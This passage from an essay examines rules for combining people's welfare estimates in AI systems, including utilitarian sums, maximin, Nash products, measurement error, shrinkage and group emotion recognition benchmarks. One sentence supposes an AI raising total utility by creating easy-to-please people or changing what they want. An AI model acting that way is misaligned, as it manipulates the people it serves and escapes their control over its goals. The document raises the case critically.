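The theorem also doesn't force anyone to accept a utility monster. In a comment, the post's author says that one can multiply the monster's utility by a small number so that it no longer dominates. This is true because the theorem allows any positive weights, but it also means that the theorem alone doesn't determine which option to choose. If we treat the welfare numbers for Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev as utilities and give everyone a weight of 1, option A has the highest sum. Raising Dev's weight to 3 gives B the highest sum, and raising it to 8 gives C the highest. All three choices are compatible with Harsanyi's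 premises, so a designer who wants B for reasons of fairness can choose weights that produce it. The theorem does rule out changing the weights from one decision to the next to suit each case.

The discussion below the post includes a case much like Diamond's. One agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants 90% of it turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that simply picked one of them would leave the other worse off than fighting would, while a coin toss would give each a 50% chance. But an AI that obeys expected utility theory can't prefer the toss to both of the certain outcomes. According to the discussion, Yudkowsky suggested letting the toss decide which goals the AI will have. A critic replies that the two agents then have to work out the compromise themselves, and the AI never represents what they jointly want. The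 suggestion still seems good in practice, since both agents would prefer it to fighting. It also means the fairness comes from how people choose the AI's goals, before the AI starts adding anything up.

The theorem also assumes that people obey expected utility theory. Commenters point out that real people don't, and the reply is that the AI would first work out what their preferences would be if they were consistent. Different ways of doing this could give different utilities, and the theorem doesn't determine which to use. The author acknowledges that the theorem also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. An AI that could create people or change what they want might raise total utility by producing people who are easy to please.

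Harsanyi's theorem gives an AI designer a good reason to avoid rules that pass up opportunities everyone would welcome, at least when people agree on the probabilities and care about their prospects. It doesn't justify giving people equal weights. It also gives little support to adding up readings from people's faces, because its utilities come from preferences between gambles. A camera's rating of 0.75 for Dev's mood doesn't show whether he would accept a 25% risk of option A for a 75% chance of option C.

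## Rules for combining estimates, and how errors affect them

A designer who can compare people's welfare in every respect still has several rules to choose from. Suppose the numbers for Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev are correct, a point means the same for each of them, and their scales share a meaningful zero. The table applies five rules to their three options.

| Option | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev | Sum | Lowest | Product | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
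|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 9, 1 | 29 | 1 | 810 | 10.16 | 6.70 |
| B | 8, 7, 7, 4 | 26 | 4 | 1,568 | 10.12 | 7.36 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 5 | 625 | 8.94 | 6.44 |

As before, the sum picks A, maximin picks C and the Nash product picks B. Adding square roots narrowly picks A too. Adding logarithms always picks the same option as the Nash product, here B, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

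### What each rule gives up

The sum rule chooses the option with the largest $\sum_i u_i$, where $u_i$ is person $i$'s welfare. Its moral appeal is that a point of welfare counts the same whoever receives it. Anyone who prefers B to A has to explain why Ana, Ben and Chloe's six points should matter less than Dev's three.

The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that this reasoning treats a group like a single person. A dentist's patient benefits from her own discomfort, but Dev gets nothing in return for his 1. A utilitarian can answer that B also imposes losses, and on three people instead of one. That is true, but none of the three ends up nearly as badly off as Dev does under A, and the sum does not reflect this.

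Some proposals for AI sum people's feelings directly. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) suggest showing people a simulation of a future event, perhaps in virtual reality, and recording how pleasant they find it from moment to moment. The event's score is $\sum_n \int_{t_0}^{T} I_n(t)\,dt$, where $I_n(t)$ is the pleasantness of person $n$'s experience at time $t$. They have not tested the idea. They say that a society would have to agree on an aggregation method but not on personal preferences. This understates the difficulty, because people with different preferences will often favour different methods.

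Maximin chooses the option with the largest $\min_i u_i$. Rawls defended a version of it by asking which principles people would accept if they did not know their own place in society. C is attractive to someone who might turn out to be Dev, because nobody gets less than 5. Harsanyi drew the opposite conclusion from a similar thought experiment, since someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people would expect 7.25 from A and 5 from C.

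Rawls therefore needed a reason for extreme caution. He gave several, but they concern the basic institutions of a society, where a bad result can ruin a whole life, and they apply poorly to setting an office's temperature. Maximin can also impose large losses on others for a small gain to the worst-off person. Moving from B to C gives Dev one point and takes seven from the other three, and the rule would still choose C if Dev gained only a hundredth of a point.

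The Nash product chooses the option with the largest $\prod_i (u_i - d_i)$, where $d_i$ is person $i$'s benchmark, here 0. It compares proportional changes, so moving from A to B nearly doubles the product by quadrupling Dev's welfare and cutting everyone else's by about a fifth. Supporters see the result as a deal fair bargainers could accept, because any option that leaves someone at their benchmark scores zero.

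Proportions give odd results near or below the benchmark, though. Raising Dev from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising Ana from 5 to 10. If one person gets 0 under every option, every product is 0 and the rule can't rank the options. If two people are at −3, their numbers multiply to +9, the same as if both were at +3.

A prioritarian rule chooses the option with the largest $\sum_i f(u_i)$, where $f$ is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. The AI Safety Book describes such rules as giving extra weight to the wellbeing of the worse off. More exactly, they give extra weight to *gains* by the worse off. This matches a common moral judgement, which Derek Parfit did much to develop, that helping someone matters more the worse off they are. The rule avoids maximin's extremes, but someone has to decide how quickly $f$ flattens.

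### How much priority to give

One formula connects the rules so far:

$$W_\alpha = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

with $\sum_i \log u_i$ in its place when $\alpha = 1$. The higher $\alpha$ is, the more priority the worse off receive. The formula gives the plain sum at $\alpha = 0$, ranks options as square roots do at 0.5 and as the Nash product does at 1, and approaches maximin as $\alpha$ grows without limit. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, present the same family, but their version omits the division by $1-\alpha$, without which the formula would favour lower welfare whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 1.

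In the four-person example, A wins when $\alpha$ is below about 0.53, B wins between about 0.53 and 6.8, and C wins above that. People who disagree substantially about priority could therefore still agree on B. But the example was designed so that the rules would give different answers, and the middle range may be narrower in other cases.

Another way to favour equality is to subtract a penalty for the gaps between people. Moore and colleagues test a rule of this kind. In a simple version, the score is $(1-\beta)\sum_i u_i - \beta G$, where $G$ is the average gap between two people and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The average gaps are 4.5 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, so the rule picks A when $\beta$ is below about 0.55, B when it is between about 0.55 and 0.75, and C when it is above 0.75.

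This rule looks much like prioritarianism, but it can reject a change that helps someone and harms no one. If all four people have 5 and one of them could have 9 without making the others worse off, the rule with $\beta = 0.7$ scores the improvement at 5.8 and the original at 6, so it leaves that person at 5. A prioritarian rule never does this, because $f$ always rises when someone's welfare does. Anyone who accepts the Pareto condition should therefore build concern for the worse off into $f$ instead of penalising gaps.

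The powerful AI that Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines would need such a rule for all of humanity. With $u_d$ as the 0-to-1 rating from the model of person $d$, Hibbard considers three ways to combine the ratings of the set $D$ of all people:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d, \qquad \min_{d \in D} u_d, \qquad \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} f(u_d).$$

He starts with the average, which gives everyone an equal say and reduces noise, because inconsistencies in people's ratings partly cancel out over a large population. He then considers Rawls's alternative, the minimum. He rejects it because even the most progressive societies also help their other citizens, so an AI that helped only the least contented person might be politically unrealistic. The minimum also works badly when nothing can satisfy some people, or when people die.

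His compromise is the third formula, in which $f$ always increases, but more and more slowly. He compares it to progressive taxation and means-tested benefits, which many societies already accept. He thinks it also gives minorities some protection, though how much depends on $f$.

Hibbard's reasons support *some* priority for the worse off but don't establish how much, and he leaves $f$ open. Both $u^{0.5}$ and $u^{0.4}$ meet his conditions. With the example's numbers divided by 10 to fit his scale, A scores higher under the first function and B under the second. The comparison with taxes helps little, since countries tax and redistribute to very different degrees.

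### Choosing what a group watches

Designers of group recommender systems, which suggest films or music to several people at once, have used these rules for decades. PolyLens, a film recommender, scored each film by the lowest rating among the group's members, on the theory that a small group is only as happy as its least happy member. Recommender researchers call this maximin rule "least misery". INTRIGUE, which suggested sights to tourist groups, used an average that gave more weight to children and disabled people.

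MusicFX chose the radio station for a company gym. Users rated stations from −2 to +2, and the software added 2 to each rating and squared the result, which widened the gap between popular and less popular stations. It used a version of "average without misery", a rule that removes any option someone rates below a threshold and then picks the one with the highest average. The software chose at random from the top few stations, with better chances for higher scores, so that it wouldn't always play the same one.

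In the four-person example, average without misery picks A if the threshold is 1, B if it is 4, and C if it is 5. The rule is easy to explain and guarantees everyone a minimum. But with a threshold of 4, an estimate of 3.9 for one person rules out an option and an estimate of 4.1 does not, although the difference hardly matters to that person. Above the threshold, the rule ignores who is worse off.

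In *Group modeling*, Masthoff applied ten rules to the same ratings of ten video clips by three imaginary viewers. One clip, which two viewers rated 10 and the third rated 1, came first under a rule where each viewer votes for their favourites, sixth under the average and last under least misery. Average without misery removed it. Masthoff also asked 39 computing students which clips the three viewers should watch together. The students' choices resembled those made by the average, least misery and average without misery, and showed concern for fairness and for sparing each viewer misery.

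In a second experiment, people predicted how satisfied they would be with the sequences that different rules produced. Multiplying the ratings did best at satisfying everyone. Participants cared more than Masthoff expected about each viewer getting to see their favourite clip, even if it made another viewer miserable. Over a sequence of clips, viewers can take turns getting clips they like, but a rule that uses only the lowest rating for each clip doesn't account for this.

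Taking turns works better if the system can predict when someone will tolerate a clip they dislike. Masthoff and Gatt, in *In Pursuit of Satisfaction and the Prevention of Embarrassment*, therefore model mood as it changes through a sequence. In their preferred version, a viewer's satisfaction $S$ becomes

$$S_{\text{new}} = \frac{\delta S + I + \varepsilon(\delta S - I)}{1 + \delta}$$

after an item whose impact on its own would be $I$. The first parameter, $\delta$, sets how much of the earlier mood persists. The second, $\varepsilon$, sets how far that mood colours the new item, so a disliked clip does less harm to someone who is already enjoying the evening.

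Masthoff and Gatt tested the model on 22 students who did three word-recognition tasks of varying difficulty and rated their satisfaction after each. The preferred version fitted most students' ratings well. This is weak support, because Masthoff and Gatt chose the best $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ for each student and then judged the fit on only two ratings per student. They acknowledge that the fitted values may not predict new ratings.

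Mood can also spread between viewers. One formula adds $\zeta(S_v - S_u)$ to viewer $u$'s satisfaction for each other viewer $v$, so a positive $\zeta$ moves $u$'s satisfaction towards that of the others, and a negative one represents envy or gloating. In a questionnaire, 23 students imagined watching television with different companions. More of them expected a companion's enjoyment to increase their own when the companion was someone they respected or shared everything with than when it was someone they only made deals with.

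If moods do spread, the maximin choice can change. Suppose the numbers in the example describe moods before any spreading, and $\zeta$ is 0.15 for everyone. Dev then rises from 1 to 4.75 under A and from 4 to 5.5 under B, because the others cheer him up. The maximin choice is now B instead of C. A still has the highest sum, because whatever one person gains from another's mood, the other loses. If Dev instead resents the others' pleasure, B becomes worse for him and the case for C gets stronger.

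Masthoff and Gatt also used their model to compare the rules in simulations. Multiplying ratings did best when a group's satisfaction was defined as that of its least satisfied member, and averaging did best when it was defined as the members' average. An experiment can show how each rule affects each viewer, but researchers must decide how to score a group before they can say which rule is best.

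Another drawback of least misery is that it can reveal private tastes. Twelve students and staff imagined that a DJ used the rule and had not played a song they loved. All of them were fairly sure that somebody in the group hated the song (an average of 6.5 on a 1-to-7 scale). In a small group, it may be easy to guess who. The same problem would affect an office system that turned up the heating whenever its estimate for one person fell.

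### Which compromises people prefer

Moore and colleagues tested these rules against the choices of members of the American public, whereas philosophers usually test them against their own intuitions about a few invented cases. Participants saw many sets of three health proposals and picked the "best compromise" from each set. Each proposal helped three groups of equal size by cutting waiting times, travel times or costs, or by adding years of life. The study had four versions, with 102 participants each, which differed in the charts shown with the numbers.

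When the sum and the Nash product favoured different proposals, most people chose the one favoured by the product. Among those who saw a bar chart, 76% of answers matched the product and 12% the sum, even though the areas in the chart corresponded to the sum. Without a chart, 54% matched the product, 17% the sum and 29% neither. Even when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of answers without a chart chose it, which is not much better than guessing.

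The result is clearer evidence of a dislike of leaving one group out than of a preference for multiplying benefits. Every benefit in the main scenarios was 1, 51 or 101, so the two rules disagree outright only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, and another gives everyone 51. The first has the larger total, 203 against 153, but the second has the larger product. Maximin and the sum of square roots also favor the second, so choosing it is not evidence for the product over either of them.

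Moore and colleagues found the same trend with random benefits between 1 and 101. They also report that people preferred the product's choices to maximin's where the two differed, and to the choices of the rule that penalises gaps. These comparisons support the product more directly than the trend does, though for some weights on the penalty, the product and the gap-penalising rule always gave the same choice. Earlier experiments they cite found that people prefer the largest total to the highest minimum. Together, the studies suggest that many people want a compromise between the largest total and the highest minimum, but not that they want the particular compromise that multiplication gives.

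The answers do not refute utilitarianism either, because the numbers were days, minutes, years and dollars, not welfare. Someone who thinks the first 50 dollars help a group more than the next 50 can choose the equal proposal to maximise total welfare. If welfare rises with the logarithm of the benefit, total welfare and the product of benefits always rank proposals in the same order. The phrase "best compromise" may also have encouraged people to split the benefits evenly.

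The choice of rule often makes no difference. When Moore and colleagues generated benefits at random, the sum and the product disagreed in 17% of cases. In three existing collections of moral judgements, they disagreed in roughly 1% (the largest had 1,521 disagreements among 98,694 cases). These rates depend heavily on how researchers turn judgements into numbers, but they suggest that a system could often act without deciding which rule is right, and ask people about the cases where the rules conflict.

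### Random errors

So far we have assumed that the estimates are correct. Now suppose that 100 people are equally well off, and that the system's reading of each person has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. The average reading has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so it is nearly right, as Hibbard's remark about noise suggests. But the lowest reading will on average be 2.5 points below the truth, because it is the one with the largest downward error.

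| People | Typical error of the average | Average position of the lowest reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 below the truth |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.5 below the truth |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 3.9 below the truth |

As more people are included, the average of their estimates becomes more accurate, but the minimum becomes less accurate. In this case, a system that sent help to the person with the lowest reading would appear to follow a principle but would be choosing someone at random.

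The downward shift does less damage when the system compares two options for the same 100 people with equally noisy readings, since it lowers both minimums by about the same amount. If the readings for one option are noisier, perhaps because it is unfamiliar, that option will look worse than it is. The shift also matters for average without misery, which compares readings with a fixed threshold. If everyone's true welfare is 6 and the threshold is 4, each person has about a 2% chance of a reading below it. The rule then wrongly rejects the option 9% of the time with four people and 90% of the time with 100.

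If all twelve numbers in the four-person example have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the sum still picks A about 86% of the time, and the Nash product picks B about three-quarters of the time. Maximin picks C only 49% of the time and nearly always picks B otherwise. This is because any of the four people can get a falsely low estimate under C, but only Dev is likely to under B, which cancels C's one-point advantage.

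These percentages measure how often a rule makes the same choice as it would with correct numbers, not how good the choice is. Maximin's usual mistake is choosing B instead of C, which leaves the worst-off person one point lower and the other three better off. The Nash product's mistakes come mostly from Dev's low number under A. If the system estimates his 1 as a 2, the product for A doubles to 1,620 and exceeds B's, while A's sum changes by only one point.

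### Errors that a whole group shares

More people or more readings can average out independent errors, but not an error that is in the same direction for a whole subgroup. Such errors are realistic, since the accuracy of emotion recognition has varied with age and culture. If 20 of the 100 equally well-off people are elderly and the system reads them 1 point too low, on top of the random errors, this lowers the average by 0.2 points. The effect would be the same with a million people if a fifth of them were elderly.

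The effect on who appears worst off is much larger. The bias raises the chance that one of the 20 elderly people has the lowest reading from 20% to about 74%, so most of the help under maximin goes to a group that needs it no more than anyone else. If the system instead reads these people 1 point too high, perhaps because they smile out of politeness, the chance is less than 2%.

Like Dev's polite smile, a constant bias of this kind doesn't change the sum's ranking of options, but underestimating how strongly a group's feelings change can. Suppose a new policy would give each of the 20 elderly people 3 points and take half a point from each of the other 80. The true total would rise by 20. If the system registers only half of any change in an elderly face, it calculates a gain of 30 and a loss of 40, and rejects the policy. In effect, each elderly person counts half as much as each of the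 others, although the formula gives everyone equal weight.

Both errors affect a prioritarian rule. Estimating someone's welfare too low places them on the steep part of $f$, where gains count for more, while compressing the range of their estimates makes each gain look smaller. These errors can partly cancel or reinforce each other, so a designer can't assume that their effect on the rule will be moderate just because it is a compromise between the sum and maximin.

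### Shrinking noisy estimates

Statisticians often correct noisy readings by moving them towards the group's average, a method called shrinkage. If $x_i$ is person $i$'s reading and $m$ is the average, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{u}_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}\,(x_i - m),$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of people's true welfare and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the error in $i$'s reading. When people truly differ a lot and readings are precise, the fraction is close to 1 and the readings barely move. In the case of the 100 equally well-off people, $\tau$ is 0, so everyone's estimate becomes the average and the spurious worst-off person disappears.

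Shrinkage brings people's estimates closer together. It keeps them in the same order if all the readings are equally noisy, but it can change the order if some are noisier than others. Suppose the average is 5 and $\tau$ is 1. Ben has a reading of 2 with an error of 2, and Chloe has a reading of 3 with an error of 0.5. Shrinkage moves Ben to 4.4 and Chloe to 3.4, so a system following maximin would help Chloe instead of Ben. That is sensible, because the evidence that Chloe is badly off is much better.

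The method works less well for people who are always hard to read. For someone with Parkinson's disease, for example, a careful system will use a large $\sigma_i$ and estimate that she feels much like everyone else. This minimises the average error across the group, but her estimate will rarely reflect her distress. Changing the formula can't recover what the camera didn't record, so the remedy is to get better evidence about her, such as by asking her.

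Shrinkage doesn't remove shared bias either. Moving the elderly group's readings towards the overall average reduces the bias, but it equally reduces any real difference between the groups. The bias remains unchanged if the readings are moved towards the elderly group's own average instead. A designer can't tell from the readings alone whether the elderly people feel worse or only look as if they do. Finding out requires other evidence, such as reports from members of both groups, and some reason to think that the groups report their feelings in the same way.

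Maximin can go wrong even with a good set of shrunken estimates. Suppose 100 people's true welfare has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the measurement errors have the same standard deviation. On average, the worst-off person is 2.5 points below the mean, while the lowest raw reading is about 3.5 below it and the lowest shrunken estimate only about 1.8 below it. Each shrunken estimate is the best single guess about one person, but the lowest of them tends to overstate the welfare of the worst-off person. To estimate the lowest true welfare, the system should generate many sets of possible true values that fit the readings, find the minimum in each set, and average the minimums.

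### Estimating first or combining first

When a system is uncertain, it can work out each person's expected welfare and then apply the rule (economists call this the *ex ante* approach). Alternatively, it can apply the rule to each possible outcome and then average the results (the *ex post* approach).

Suppose a coin toss decides who benefits. In the first gamble, heads gives Ana 1 and Dev 0, and tails gives Ana 0 and Dev 1. In the second, heads gives each of them 1 and tails gives each of them 0. In both gambles, each person has an even chance of 1 or 0.

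| Rule and order | Exactly one benefits | Both benefit or neither does |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, either order | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum, estimating first | ½ | ½ |
| Minimum, combining first | 0 | ½ |
| Product, estimating first | ¼ | ¼ |
| Product, combining first | 0 | ½ |

The order of estimating and combining never matters for the sum, because the expected value of a total is the total of the expected values. It does matter for the minimum and the product. The gambles look identical if the system estimates first, but if it combines first, the first gamble has a value of 0 because somebody is certain to end up with 0.

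Hibbard's AI first applies the rule to people's ratings within each possible future, then averages the results over futures, weighted by probability. It would therefore strongly prefer the second gamble under the minimum rule, but would be indifferent between the two under his compromise, since both give an expected total of $f(1) + f(0)$. A prioritarian rule depends on how badly off each person is, not on whether people fare badly together or separately.

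Combining first fits the view that what matters is how people actually end up. But it can go against everyone's wishes. In the earlier example, if the winner of the coin toss got 1.2 instead of 1, both Ana and Dev would choose the toss, yet the expected minimum would still favour equal shares. There can also be good reasons to prefer that exactly one person loses. Parents who take separate flights accept a greater chance that their children will lose one parent in order to reduce the chance of losing both.

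Another objection to prioritarian rules involves decisions that affect only one person. Suppose Dev can have a welfare of 4 for certain or an even chance of 0 and 9. The gamble has the higher expected welfare, 4.5. But a rule that takes the square root of welfare scores the certain option at 2 and the gamble at 1.5, so it ranks the option with lower expected welfare higher, even though nobody else is affected. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that this is a mistake, because the reason for favouring the worse off comes from conflicts between different people. A prioritarian can avoid this result by estimating each person's expected welfare before taking square roots, but then has to say that tossing a coin to decide who gets 1 and who gets 0 is as good as giving both people ½ for certain.

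Systems that read emotions often fix the order of estimating and combining by accident. A controller that assigns each person one number and then applies a rule estimates first, which discards any information about how the uncertainties are related. Suppose a thermal camera detects that one of two people in a room is shivering but can't tell which. If 0 stands for shivering and 1 for comfort, each person's estimate is ½, so the minimum is also ½. That suggests both people are moderately comfortable, although the camera's evidence shows that one of them is certainly cold.

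## The mood of a group as a single quantity

Some systems discard individual estimates, or never make them, and describe a whole group with one number or label. Engineers call this group emotion recognition. A classroom system might report that the class is "neutral" without describing any particular pupil. How useful such a label is depends partly on which of two things "the mood of the group" means.

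### A shared mood and an average of moods

The mood of a group can mean a summary of how its members feel, such as their average, which exists even for four strangers in four cities. It can also mean a mood that people have together, like the tension in a meeting after someone threatens to resign. *Dynamics of Collective Group Affect* (Prabhu, Tsfasman and colleagues, 2025) uses "group affect" for a mood or emotion that members experience jointly. It draws on the organisational researchers Sigal Barsade and Andrew Knight, who describe group affect as a combination of the members' feelings and the influence of the group's emotional context.

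On this account, the members' feelings create the group's mood, which then changes how each of them feels. People may catch a feeling from one another, as when one person's excited voice makes everyone speak faster, and their feelings become more alike. Their feelings may also grow further apart when they react to one person's feeling with a different one, as when colleagues gasp at somebody's story of bad luck.

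Four people who all feel 5 out of 10 don't necessarily share a mood. If they are alone in separate rooms, they happen to feel the same. A group can also have a mood that one member doesn't feel. A wedding party may be joyful even though the bride's brother is miserable.

Researchers can measure a group's average mood by asking each member how they feel. If they want to measure a shared mood, they can check that the answers agree before averaging them, or have observers rate the group as a whole. Prabhu and colleagues trained psychology students to follow a group's whole interaction and rate its affect in 15-second windows. The members' voices and faces tended to converge at emotionally intense moments and diverge when the group's affect was neutral. This fits the theory that people catch emotions from one another, but observers may also find a strong group mood easier to recognise when everyone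 is behaving alike.

### Averaging faces, and weighting them

The simplest machine method finds every face in an image, estimates how happy each one looks, and averages the estimates. Dhall and Goecke (2012) used it in *Group Expression Intensity Estimation in Videos via Gaussian Processes* to find the happiest moment in a film clip. Their scale ran from neutral through smiles and laughs to "thrilled", so someone in tears could not score lower than someone who was bored.

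They also tried giving some faces more weight than others. If $I_i$ is the happiness estimate for face $i$ and there are $N$ faces, the group's score is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i I_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ depends mainly on the relative size of the face, $\theta_i = s_i/\bar{s}$, where $s_i$ is the distance between the eyes in the image and $\bar{s}$ is its average over all the faces. Dhall and Goecke then adjust the weight for the face's distance from the centre of the image.

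Dhall and his co-workers later used a formula of the same form for HAPPEI, a collection of group photographs with six levels of happiness. *A Global Alignment Kernel based Approach for Group-level Happiness Intensity Estimation* (2018) describes its weights as combining global and local context. A version in *Feature Extraction via Recurrent Random Deep Ensembles* (2017) divides the size of each face, used as a measure of visibility, by the sum of its distances from all the other faces, so someone who stands apart from the group counts for less.

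Suppose Ana and Ben sit near the camera, each with 60 pixels between the eyes, and Chloe and Dev sit at the back, each with 20. The average is 40, so weighting by face size alone gives Ana and Ben weights of 1.5 and Chloe and Dev weights of 0.5. If Ana and Ben's moods are both 10 and Chloe and Dev's are both 0, the group scores 7.5. If the pairs swap seats and everyone's mood stays the same, the group scores 2.5.

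Halving someone's distance from the camera roughly doubles their weight in the group's mood estimate. Children count for less because their eyes are closer together, and so does anyone turned partly away from the camera.

These weights suit Dhall and Goecke's task of choosing frames to summarise a video, because viewers notice large faces. Ten people's ratings of the resulting summaries supported the weighting. But a formula that predicts how happy a group looks to a viewer is a poor guide to whose comfort should matter, since in an office it would favour whoever sat nearest the camera.

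### Classifying the whole scene

Another method never looks for individual people. Petrova, Vaufreydaz and Dessus (2020), in *Group-Level Emotion Recognition Using a Unimodal Privacy-Safe Non-Individual Approach*, describe a system that works in three steps:

1. It takes frames from a video and shrinks each one to a standard size.
2. A neural network processes the whole frame, background included, and produces a score for each of three labels: positive, neutral and negative.
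3. The system averages the scores over the frames and picks the label with the highest average.

Petrova and colleagues had little real video to train on, so they also made artificial images by pasting up to nine photographed faces onto random backgrounds. They labelled each image with the most common emotion class among its faces, or as neutral if no single class was most common. The network applies no explicit aggregation rule, but some of its training labels were set by the most common emotion.

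The researchers hoped that the network would learn to focus on people rather than the background. They checked three images with heatmaps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect the result. In the negative image, the network relied on shopfronts and overlooked most of the people. In the positive one, it focused on some people and ignored others. Three images are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a scene-level method can also give people unequal weight, and these weights are harder to discover than the ones in a formula.

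### Benchmark scores and the correct answer

Petrova and colleagues built their model for EmotiW, a series of competitions in recognising emotions outside the laboratory. The 2020 contest used VGAF, a collection of web videos of groups. Their model labelled 59.13% of the test videos correctly and came eleventh out of nineteen, while the winner reached 76.85%. Their model did worst on neutral videos, labelling 47% of them correctly.

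By 2023, systems of this kind had almost caught up. In *Multimodal Group Emotion Recognition In-the-wild Using Privacy-Compliant Features*, Augusma, Vaufreydaz and Letué (2023) reached 75.13% on the test set with a newer type of network that also used sound. They avoided any feature that could identify or track a person, such as body poses, facial landmarks or who was speaking.

Two recent systems add guidance from language models. *Incorporating Scene Context and Semantic Labels for Enhanced Group-level Emotion Recognition* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list words that go with each label, such as "joy" and "solidarity" for positive, and trains a system to connect these words with faces, objects and scenes. *LG-GER* (Khan, Li and Tong, 2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to draw boxes around revealing faces, gestures, objects and signs in the training photographs,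 describe each one, and rate how strongly it signals an emotion. A smaller model learns from these notes and then works without Gemini. The guidance improved the smaller model's accuracy by only about one percentage point on each of two photograph collections, GAF 3.0 and GroupEmoW.

The highest score on GAF 3.0 comes from a system without language guidance, described in *Variational Encoder--Multi-Decoder (VE-MD) for Privacy-by-functional-design (Group) Emotion Recognition* (Augusma, Vaufreydaz and Letué, 2026). Its network is trained to predict the outlines of bodies and faces as well as the group's emotion. The best result on GroupEmoW comes from BridgeFormer, which analyses faces, objects and scenes separately and then combines them.

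| System | GAF 3.0 | GroupEmoW |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash without further training | 75.0% | 84.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues (2025) | 81.42% | 91.18% |
| BridgeFormer (2026) | 83.58% | 94.77% |
| Khan and colleagues (2026) | 84.08% | 92.39% |
| Augusma and colleagues (2026) | 90.06% | not tested |

Khan and colleagues describe their 84.08% as the highest reported result on GAF 3.0, but the 90.06% had appeared four months earlier. The organisers have not published the test labels, so all the GAF 3.0 scores come from a validation set. Validation scores tend to be too high because researchers can consult the set while they develop a model. The three best models that Augusma and colleagues entered in 2023 scored 3 to 4.5 points lower on the VGAF test set than on its validation set. The 90.06% is therefore probably a little too high, though the lead over other systems may well be real.

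A more serious problem is that, as in most work on individual emotions, the scores measure agreement with labels that observers chose, not with what the people shown said they felt. Petrova and colleagues report that three people labelled each VGAF video and all agreed on the final label, whereas Augusma and colleagues describe a majority vote in their 2023 paper.

A model may also score well by recognising the event rather than the mood. Researchers collected the GAF photographs with search terms such as "protest", "violence" and "festival", and the GroupEmoW ones with terms such as "funeral" and "wedding". Augusma and colleagues (2023) write that protests create a negative atmosphere, yet people on a march may feel elated and united. Khan and colleagues found that their model lost only 4 to 5 points when they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other. This shows that the model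 learned more than the habits of one set of annotators, but it may still be recognising events rather than moods, since both collections came from searches for events.

Prabhu and colleagues add that psychological theories of group affect concern people who work together towards a shared purpose, while the machine-learning collections contain crowds at concerts and protests. Annotators also rated each clip separately, without seeing how the mood developed. An accuracy of 90% therefore shows that a system can predict which of three labels outsiders would give a picture. It is only indirect evidence about the members' average affect or any mood they share.

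### Two groups with the same average

Suppose the estimates are perfect, and the members of one group feel 5, 5, 5 and 5 while those of another feel 10, 10, 0 and 0. In the last row of the table, 10 counts as positive, 5 as neutral and 0 as negative.

| Method | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted average, happy pair in front | 5 | 7.5 |
| Weighted average, unhappy pair in front | 5 | 2.5 |
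| Most common label, neutral if tied | Neutral | Neutral |

The first group may share a mood, but the second almost certainly doesn't, and "neutral" describes nobody in it. A teacher who receives that label can't tell whether the lesson is a bit dull or two pupils are in distress. A livelier lesson might help in the first case, but in the second the teacher needs to talk privately with the two pupils. Maximin and the Nash product would give very different results for the two groups, since the lowest number is 5 in one and 0 in the other, but neither can be calculated from a group label.

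Reporting the standard deviation as well would help here, because it is 0 in the first group and 5 in the second. But it wouldn't distinguish the groups 9, 5, 5, 5 and 7, 7, 7, 3, which both have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. One person is doing much better than the rest in the former and much worse in the latter. A count of the people below some threshold would reveal the difference, but it would require an estimate for each person and still wouldn't show who needs help.

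Benchmarks with one label per image can even reward a system for overlooking a person who is doing badly. Khan and colleagues show a crowd with mixed expressions that annotators had labelled neutral. Their model focused on one person near the centre, whose expression was ambiguously negative, and labelled the crowd negative. This counted as a mistake on the benchmark, but that person's expression might have been the most useful part of the picture for someone who wanted to know whether anybody was upset.

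Similarly, when training one component of the model, Khan and colleagues kept only the Gemini notes whose emotion matched the label for the whole image, which removed about a third of the notes. Some of the discarded notes were probably wrong, but others may have described people who felt differently from the rest of the group.

### Privacy and the people who are doing badly

Petrova and colleagues designed their software to avoid estimating individual pupils' emotions. They want to help new teachers improve by analysing the atmosphere in their classrooms, but they worry that cameras and microphones could turn a classroom into a place of surveillance. Without estimates for each pupil, nobody can use the software's output to compile a record of one pupil's bad moods.

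That is a real benefit, and it seems to sacrifice little accuracy. Augusma and colleagues reached 75.13% in 2023, 1.7 points below the best earlier result, which came from a system that analysed individuals. But this comparison covers only accuracy on group labels. The larger drawback is that even a perfect group label would not identify the two pupils at 0.

The privacy protection is also limited, because the camera still records every face and anyone who keeps the video can run a different program on it. Augusma and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that their design provides no formal anonymisation. Petrova and colleagues argue that their network has a privacy advantage because nobody can easily tell what it has learned. This is a poor argument, because the same opacity makes it hard to check that the network has learned nothing about individuals.

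The 2026 system also analyses people's bodies and faces internally. Its best version predicts a separate skeleton for each person and passes this information to the part that classifies the group's emotion. Without that information, accuracy on GAF 3.0 falls from 90% to about 83%. A version that draws one map of all the limbs and facial features, without assigning them to people, scores 89.92%, so keeping people separate adds almost nothing to accuracy on this task.

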